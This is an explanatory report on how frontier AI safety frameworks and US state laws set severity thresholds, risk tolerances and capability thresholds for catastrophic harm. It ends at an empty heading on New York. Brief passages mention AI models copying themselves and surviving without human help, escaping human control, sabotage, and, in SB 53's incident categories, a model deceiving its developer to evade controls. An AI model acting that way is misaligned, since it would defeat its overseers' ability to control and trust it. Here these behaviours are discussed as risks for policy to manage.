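# Numerical severity thresholds and risk-tolerance statements in frontier AI policies

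## What a severity threshold says and what it leaves unsaid

A severity threshold is an amount of harm, usually a number of deaths or a sum of money, above which an AI developer or a lawmaker treats an event as severe, catastrophic or critical. The figures range from more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in California law to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's policy. They apply to disasters that the most capable AI models might contribute to, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A severity threshold defines the size of the disaster, but most of the policies do not specify how likely a disaster of that size may be before a developer must hold a model back.

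### Frontier models and the Seoul commitments

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

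A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits the gravest risks of frontier AI models. Companies give these documents different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR, the research nonprofit that introduced the concept, counted twelve by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies rewrite them often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone.

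The frameworks leave out most of the AI risks people worry about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, explains that developers handle most risks through other policies and reserve the frameworks for extreme risks. In practice, these are mostly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways.

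Many of the frameworks exist because of the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed on 21 May 2024 at an international summit in Seoul. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories. Each company promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable". Four more companies have joined since.

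In the full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to explain how they set their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. They agreed to proceed with a model only if they judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the thresholds, and in extreme cases "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The UK Government reported that 27 nations agreed at the close of the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

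Calling a risk "intolerable" is a judgment about how much risk to accept, but the signatories left themselves free to base their thresholds on estimates of risk, model capabilities, existing safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or something else. That freedom explains much of the variety in the thresholds that followed.

### Four kinds of threshold

Koessler and her co-authors define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, the usual definition in safety engineering. Either can vary while the other stays fixed.

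People who write about AI policy use "threshold" for at least four different statements about a model that might help an attacker release a toxic agent and kill 1,000 people. The UK's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies, treats an event with more than 1,000 fatalities as catastrophic.

| Kind of threshold | What it measures | Applied to the example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | The amount of harm | An attack that kills 1,000 people is severe |
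| Risk threshold | The likelihood of harm of a given severity | The chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people must not exceed one in 10,000 a year |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | The model can guide a novice through making the agent |
| Compute threshold | The amount of calculation used in training | Training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations |

A little arithmetic shows why the statement about severity sets no limit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product:

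expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone attempts the attack once every two years and that each attempt has a 2% chance of success. A successful attack then happens once a century on average, and the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 10 a year. Now suppose the chance of success is 2 in 100,000. A successful attack then happens once in 100,000 years on average, and the expected number of deaths is one a century. The risk is a thousand times lower, but the severity is still 1,000 deaths. A company whose policy states only that 1,000 deaths is severe could release the model in both cases or in neither without breaking its policy.

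The risk threshold in the table does separate the two cases. At a limit of one chance in 10,000 a year, the company must hold back the model in the first case and may release it in the second. US aviation regulators state their limit on catastrophic failures per flight-hour, and an AI developer would similarly have to say whether its limit applies to each model, to all its models together or to the whole industry. If twenty developers each ran a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the combined chance would be close to one in 500.

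Nobody could consistently apply a bare severity figure as a ban on any model that might conceivably contribute to 1,000 deaths, because nobody can show that the chance is zero. Something like this reading still shaped early practice. Koessler and her co-authors observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how probable that was. They warned that this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may never get access to the model and society may improve its defences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that leaving out how attackers, targets and defences interact can lead an assessment to underestimate the risk as easily as overstate it.

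Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Nine of the twelve policies that METR counted contain them. Developers use them because a company can test whether its model gives a novice correct instructions, but not how often novices will kill people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls capabilities an indirect proxy for risk and defends them as a workable compromise. But in the example, whether the model can guide a novice is only one factor in the chance of 1,000 deaths. That chance also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, how skilled they are, and how prepared police and hospitals are, all of which can change while the model stays the same. Jackson and her co-authors object that capability tests measure neither the probability nor the severity of the resulting harm.

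Compute thresholds are even less directly related to harm. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The number is a reasonable first filter because regulators can check it early and easily. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is safe, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same abilities with less computation.

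The vocabulary is not settled, so a policy may use these terms differently from this report. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, used "risk thresholds" for what are capability thresholds under the definitions above.

### Tolerance, safeguards and baselines

Risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation says it will accept, whether in numbers or in words. The US standards agency NIST describes it as a readiness to bear risk to achieve one's objectives, and its AI guidance lets each organisation set its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that in AI this decision often falls to the companies. A risk threshold states a tolerance precisely. "We accept only low risk" also states a tolerance, but two people who agree on every fact about a model could disagree on whether the model meets that standard. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*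 (2025) proposes that a risk threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict.

Three further terms describe which risk a developer is measuring. In the example, suppose the chance of a successful attack is one in 1,000 a year without any help from AI. It rises to one in 100 when the model is available without safeguards, and falls to one in 500 with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

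Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, here one in 500. The Seoul signatories promised to compare it with their thresholds. Absolute risk is the whole risk, including any that would have existed anyway, so it is also one in 500 once the safeguards work. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to a chosen baseline. It is one in 1,000 if the baseline is a world without AI.

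The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and it varies by developer. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model makes possible something that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, do not. A baseline like Meta's moves every time a competitor releases a model. If ten models in a row each raised the yearly chance of the attack by one in 1,000 over whatever came before, no single release would look alarming, but the chance would rise from one in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The companies' own forum concedes the problem, which it calls "risk creep", but defends moving baselines, arguing that a fixed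 one could handicap a careful developer while less careful rivals press ahead, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

For some dangers, it barely makes sense to subtract a baseline risk without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out a way to estimate how much AI adds to existing threats, notes that an AI system escaping human control has no such baseline.

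### What a severity figure can do

A figure such as 1,000 deaths can do three quite different jobs in a policy or a law.

A severity threshold can mark which risks a policy covers. A developer cannot give every possible misuse of a model the same scrutiny, so it can use the threshold to include help with poisoning a city's water supply and exclude help with cheating in an exam. This requires very little information about likelihood. The Frontier Model Forum asks only for a credible pathway to extreme harm, and adds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely to occur. OpenAI uses its figure this way, to define "severe harm", and then describes the capabilities that would meaningfully increase the risk of it.

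A severity figure can also trigger a legal duty. California law uses one to define "catastrophic risk" and requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. Developers choose those thresholds, and the law sets no maximum probability for the risk.

Finally, a severity figure can be combined with a maximum acceptable likelihood to make a rule for deciding whether to release a model. The rule works only if someone estimates the actual likelihood and acts on the estimate. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have long used such rules, and several researchers have proposed them for AI.

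Most figures in AI policies serve only the first two purposes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies against a list of criteria, gave OpenAI's policy 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance because it names a scale of harm but attaches no probability to any specific risk. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote about the EU's code of practice for AI developers and found acceptable levels of risk "almost universally undefined" across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five leading companies with fuller frameworks but criticised them for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds.

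Developers have a serious reason for the omission. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of data about how components fail, whereas AI developers have almost no history of catastrophes to count and face attackers who adapt. Anterola and his co-authors had this problem when they tried to turn companies' thresholds into estimates of expected harm. They could produce numbers for cyberattacks, but they had to use their own judgement for many of the values, and the estimate they used for the world's existing cybercrime losses ranged from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They concluded that there was too little evidence to support any figure for biological weapons.

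That is a good argument against trusting a precise probability but a weaker one for stating no tolerance, since a company can say how much risk it would accept before it knows how much it is taking. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the company accepts some risk with each release whether or not it states a tolerance. They give the example of a developer whose decision to deploy a system makes it 0.01% more likely that someone with bad intentions obtains a biological weapon.

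## The figures in company policies

Among seven of the largest AI developers, OpenAI and xAI have written figures for deaths and dollars into their frontier safety frameworks. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have relied on words such as "severe" and "catastrophic". Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies have the longest histories, moved in opposite directions. Anthropic included figures for deaths and dollars in 2023 and replaced them with a description a year later. OpenAI replaced a vague phrase about deaths with a number, and in 2026 it adopted a second, much lower number for legal purposes.

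### Anthropic's original figures

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as the risk of "large-scale devastation," such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

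The figures indicate an order of magnitude. The company introduced them with "for example" and wrote in a footnote that it had in mind events of that size, so the definition doesn't determine whether an attack that kills 900 people is catastrophic. The figures also set no upper limit, and the company warned in the same footnote that "the long tail of catastrophes could be significantly worse than even this". The long tail consists of rare, extreme outcomes, such as a pandemic that kills millions. The same term therefore covered both an attack with 5,000 victims and human extinction.

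"Directly" also has to be read loosely. Anthropic used the word to exclude broad social changes in which AI plays an indirect part, but one of the two dangers it designed the policy around was a person using a model to help build a weapon. In that case the model only assists the person who causes the deaths.

The rest of the policy depended on the definition of "catastrophe". Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A level 1 model, such as a chess program, obviously posed no risk of catastrophe. Level 2, where the company placed its own Claude 2, covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able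 to copy itself and survive without human help. The company promised not to deploy a level 3 model until thorough testing found no risk of catastrophe. Under the figures in the footnote, that promise concerned attacks with thousands of victims and not, for example, a single poisoning.

However, nobody had to calculate deaths to apply the levels. The figures indicated what kind of disaster the company's staff should look for. The test for self-copying was whether a model succeeded at half of a list of tasks, and the company planned to develop tests for biological weapons with outside experts.

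### How Anthropic's figures disappeared

Anthropic removed the figures after 13 months, in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024. The company kept its central promise not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but it no longer defined the phrase, and the policy's glossary of twelve terms does not include "catastrophic".

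Anthropic did not announce the removal. Its changelog describes the eleven changes it considered the most notable, including a longer interval between rounds of testing, but does not mention the deleted definition or give a reason for deleting it. In the same version, the company committed to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", though this arguably applied only to later revisions. Even so, the removal was a significant change, because the definition stated the size of the disaster that the policy exists to prevent.

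Anthropic probably removed the number because it had reorganised the policy around capability thresholds and thought the number was no longer needed. Version 2.0 required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company can test for that capability without estimating how many people the weapon would kill.

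This threshold's drawback is that it has no minimum size. A crude device that releases chlorine in a room counts as a chemical weapon, just as an engineered plague counts as a biological weapon. The company acknowledged part of the difficulty in a footnote, saying it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Instead of a public threshold, it kept a list of specific capabilities of concern, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The public therefore could not see any judgement about how large an attack had to be.

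Two revisions in 2025 did not restore the figures. In March, the company added a threshold for models that substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from May, describes this as enabling biologists with the skills of a new PhD to roughly match a world-class, state-backed weapons team. The comparison conveys the company's concern about very serious harm, but it measures the attackers' skill, not the number of victims. From October 2024 to February 2026, the policy had no definition of catastrophe.

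### Catastrophe in its "plain meaning"

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, restored a definition, without a number. The company explains in a footnote that it means the worst harms advanced AI might do, such as existential threats (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term "in its plain meaning" and declines to adopt the definition in any particular law. Where a law such as California's SB 53 sets specific figures, the company deals with them in separate compliance documents.

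Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without changing this footnote, which still appears in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July.

The two examples suggest a much higher bar than the one in the 2023 policy. An attack that killed 5,000 people would easily have met the old definition. It would not threaten humanity's existence, and whether it would destabilise global systems is a matter of opinion. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and led to two wars, so even an event of that size could arguably qualify. The phrase "plain meaning" makes the bar less clear, because people ordinarily call a plane crash or a factory explosion a catastrophe, though the examples exclude such events.

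The rest of version 3.4 does not settle the question either, because Anthropic describes severity differently for each danger. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons now covers only weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", a limit that was not in version 2.0. If "catastrophic" meant close to an existential threat, very few known chemical weapons could qualify, and Anthropic would have had little reason to include them. It seems to be using the word here in something like its older, broader sense.

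Two other thresholds are not tied to a death toll. One covers AI systems capable of sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The other covers AI that automates research in fields where rapid progress could endanger international security or upset the balance of power. In both cases the harm would come later and indirectly, and would be hard to express as a number of deaths.

### COVID-19 as a yardstick

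Anthropic gives one concrete measure of the size of harm. In February 2026, it set a threshold for AI that could significantly help capable groups produce new types of chemical or biological weapons with potential damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". By version 3.4 of its policy, it had changed this to events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

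The change almost certainly dates from version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public list of updates that this version revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Its notes on the other 2026 revisions do not mention this threshold.

The revision lowered the severity threshold. A weapon that could cause a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, but no worse, meets the wording of version 3.4 (July) but not that of version 3.0 (February). Anthropic also changed what the model must be able to do. Version 3.0 required only that a model help significantly, while version 3.4 requires that it be able to replace the human expertise whose scarcity is now an obstacle to making such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. The model meets the threshold if this team could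 use it to take a new weapon from design to release, a task that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This capability requirement is probably more demanding, so a model could meet the version 3.0 threshold but not the version 3.4 one, even though the newer wording covers smaller disasters.

Readers remember COVID-19, which gives it an advantage over a round number, but it is an imprecise benchmark. Governments have reported about seven million deaths to the World Health Organization, which estimated that the true toll had reached nearly 15 million by the end of 2021. The pandemic also closed schools, shrank economies and disrupted hospitals, and Anthropic does not specify which of these effects a weapon would have to match. On deaths alone, the benchmark is more than a thousand times the low end of the 2023 figure.

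Anthropic still addresses harms smaller than a pandemic. The comparison with a pandemic applies only to the threshold for new weapons, and the company plans to keep strong protections in place for the threshold that covers known weapons.

### OpenAI's change from "many" to "thousands"

OpenAI first defined catastrophic risk in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". The definition "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". Its financial threshold was as definite as Anthropic's, but "many individuals" could have meant 50 people or 50,000.

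The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", which it defined as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The economic threshold stayed the same, but "many individuals" became "thousands". Grave injuries count equally with deaths, so an attack that left 3,000 people permanently disabled and killed nobody would qualify. Anthropic's 2023 examples included only deaths and financial damage.

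The 2025 definition omits the 2023 definition's reference to existential risk. It still covers the same events, because an event that killed everyone would also kill thousands, but the wording no longer shows that the company has extinction in mind.

OpenAI said it chose a high bar to ensure that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and noted that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. This is a sensible argument for reserving the most demanding procedures for the worst dangers. It does not explain why the company chose a threshold in the thousands of deaths, since it would support 500 or 50,000 equally well.

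OpenAI's definition of severe harm helps determine which risks the company tests for before each major release. A risk gets this testing only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that it could plausibly lead to severe harm. Persuasion was one of four categories in the framework's 2023 beta, where OpenAI warned that a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI removed the category in 2025, explaining that the framework was for risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems around persuasion need society-wide solutions.

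A risk can also be severe enough to qualify and still be left out of a policy's main group of risks. A nuclear explosion in a city would kill far more than a few thousand people, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main group and into a category for further research. It did so because the necessary knowledge is classified, the materials are hard to get, and nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting.

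Both versions also mention millions of deaths, in connection with biological weapons. OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention places in its most dangerous class. OpenAI writes that such a threat could cause millions of deaths. But the two thresholds differ in how new the danger is, not in the number of deaths, and the same figure of thousands applies to both. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

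### OpenAI's second definition

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

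The figures come from California's SB 53, which counts people seriously injured as well as people killed. OpenAI mentions only fatalities, but it also commits to managing catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so it probably did not intend to exclude injuries.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework operates alongside the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Both use the term "severe harm", but with different thresholds. In the Preparedness Framework, it starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it includes an incident with more than 50 deaths. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the older thresholds are 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for money.

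OpenAI attributes the difference to the two documents' purposes. The newer one exists to meet baseline legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's evolving practices, so it "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A company cannot choose which legal definition applies to it, and it may still want a separate process for the worst outcomes. But OpenAI also presents the Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond the law, and the framework's severity threshold covers fewer disasters than the law does. The framework can still go further than the law in what it requires the company to do about the dangers it covers. For instance, if a model reached a Critical capability, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified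 adequate safeguards.

OpenAI cut its severity threshold for deaths by a factor of at least 40, but the change appears to have had little effect on how it tests its models. For biological and chemical weapons, the company uses three capability tiers. A model is in tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, which is almost word for word the definition of High in the Preparedness Framework. Tier 3 likewise matches Critical, and the two upper tiers for cyberattacks closely follow the older thresholds.

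One possible reason is that the capability thresholds were cautious enough from the start to cover smaller disasters. A novice who can make a known nerve agent might kill 60 people or 6,000, depending on where and how he releases it, and testing the model cannot show which. Another possible reason is that the thresholds never depended on the figure. In either case, OpenAI's descriptions of capabilities are a better guide to when it will add safeguards than the number of deaths it specifies.

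The newer framework covers more kinds of danger. It includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own policy. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document is a public summary for both the EU's code of practice and California, so the broader list may be unrelated to the 50-death threshold.

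Anthropic similarly uses its own meaning of catastrophe in its Responsible Scaling Policy and the statutory one in its compliance documents. At both companies, how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic now depends on the document.

### The other developers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also chose figures. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it concentrated on requests that carry a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The financial figure is the same as California's and the number of deaths is twice as high. Both are far below the figures in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

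Google DeepMind gave no figure in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if its help to attackers with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. This wording implies a calculation, but nobody outside the company can do it without a value for "severe". The February 2025 version referred to a mass casualty event but gave no number of casualties either.

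Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, focuses on catastrophic outcomes, which the company describes as large-scale and devastating harm to humanity. It lists particular outcomes, such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons of "medium impact" to people with little or moderate skill, but does not put a number on medium impact. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the five criteria in its Preparedness Framework.

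Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the same month, and neither framework includes a figure for deaths or dollars. Microsoft rates dangerous capabilities on a scale from low to critical and looks for large-scale threats to national security and public safety. Amazon refers to severe risks to public safety and describes the capabilities that would create them, such as enabling a non-expert to produce and use a weapon of mass destruction.

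A policy without a figure can be as strong as one with a figure. Amazon's description of a dangerous model is close to OpenAI's, and the same model could trigger both. But without a figure, outsiders can't check whether the company's idea of "severe" has changed. When OpenAI went from "many" to "thousands", anyone could see it. If staff at a company with no figure began to treat 10,000 deaths as the starting point instead of 1,000, the published text could stay the same. Any of these companies that meets California's definition of a large frontier developer must also deal with the state's figure of 50.

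### The definitions side by side

| Company | Document and date | Deaths | Dollars | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, September 2023 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Direct damage that would not have occurred without AI |
| Anthropic | Versions 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | No figure | No figure | "Catastrophic" without a definition |
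| Anthropic | Versions 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | No figure | No figure | Existential threats, destabilised global systems; COVID-19 as the benchmark for new weapons |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | "Many individuals" killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions | Includes existential risk |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | "Severe harm" |
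| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 | 1 billion | A single incident to which a model materially contributes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | More than 100 | More than 1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | No figure | No figure | Harm on a "severe" scale |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | No figure | No figure | "Catastrophic" outcomes |
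| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | No figure | No figure | Large-scale threats to national security and public safety |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | No figure | No figure | "Severe" risks to public safety |

If terrorists used an AI model to shut down a region's power grid in winter, killing 300 people and causing $20 billion in damage, the harm would exceed the figures in xAI's policy and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, with the cost many times higher. It would fall well short of the OpenAI Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm and of the examples Anthropic gave in 2023, and even further short of an existential threat. Under the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whether the harm qualified would depend on how each company's staff interpreted the wording.

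## The figures in law

Three US states use the same severity threshold in their AI laws: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California adopted it in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed in 2026. The threshold determines which risks the largest developers must assess, document and report, but none of the three laws forbids them to release a model that might contribute to such an incident. Earlier bills in California and New York would have used their thresholds to prohibit the release of dangerous models. The European Union regulates many of the same companies without specifying a number of casualties.

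### SB 1047 and "mass casualties"

California's first attempt was the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. It set the threshold for "critical harm" at "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether ten deaths were enough and whether injured people counted.

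The bill's $500 million damage threshold applied only to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to models that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the bill mentioned only mass casualties. If a radioactive device contaminated a business district but hurt nobody, prosecutors would have had to rely on a catch-all category for other grave harms of comparable severity.

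Developers would have had several duties tied to this definition. Before training a large model, they would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

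SB 1047 also prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This wording expressed a risk tolerance without a number, so the bill combined a severity threshold with a vague limit on likelihood. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation involving one of those models started at about $10 million.

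Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a new bill, SB 53.

### From 100 people to 50

In July 2025, SB 53 had a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 16 July, described the bill as a "light-touch approach" focused on transparency. The bill would no longer stop a developer from releasing a model, but a developer that released one posing a catastrophic risk would have to publish its reasons.

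By the second hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, on 11 September, the threshold had fallen to more than 50 people. The financial threshold was still $1 billion, twice the figure in SB 1047. The Senate gave final approval two days later, by 29 votes to 8 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

The committee's September analysis does not explain the lower number. It lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and a lower threshold would not belong on that list because it widens the bill. The final law applies to smaller disasters than the July version, but most of the other changes reduced what it requires of developers. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also tightened the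 wording around the $1 billion, for example by excluding losses in the value of shares.

Both of the committee's summaries refer to 100 or 50 "deaths", but the bill itself counts serious injuries equally. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, for example, killed 13 people and severely injured about 50 more. An attack on that scale would exceed the final threshold of 50 but not the July threshold of 100. It would exceed neither if only deaths counted.

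The bill's July figures closely resemble those xAI published the following month. xAI may have taken its numbers from the bill, but the state changed the bill's figures within weeks.

### What California's threshold triggers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold, in one of three specified ways (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

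The severity threshold does not determine which companies the law covers. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its most demanding requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company whose model could help kill thousands of people is outside the law if it trained the model with less computation. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. The law's coverage is likely to grow quickly even without amendment. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

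The threshold determines what large developers must write about. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from such a risk.

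The law refers to likelihood only in the words "foreseeable and material". Most people would probably agree that a one-in-ten chance of 51 deaths is material and a one-in-a-trillion chance is not, but the law gives no figure for the cases in between. A developer has to decide which risks are likely enough to assess, and can then release the model whatever the assessment finds, as long as it follows its own framework.

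Incident reporting depends much less on the threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if someone is killed or injured as a result
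- loss of control of a model, if it kills or injures anyone
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A single injury makes an incident of the second or third kind reportable, so a developer would have to report it if a model escaped its control and injured one person. Ordinary misuse has to reach the threshold. If someone used a chatbot's advice to make a chemical weapon and killed 40 people, the developer would apparently not have to report it, because the attack would fall short of the threshold and fit none of the other categories.

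Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek fines, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. Causing a catastrophe is not itself a violation, though victims could still sue under other laws.

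SB 53 has no procedure for revising its severity threshold. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion figure for inflation. After ten years of 3% inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money, so the threshold will gradually cover smaller losses in real terms unless the legislature changes it.

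### New York's two versions

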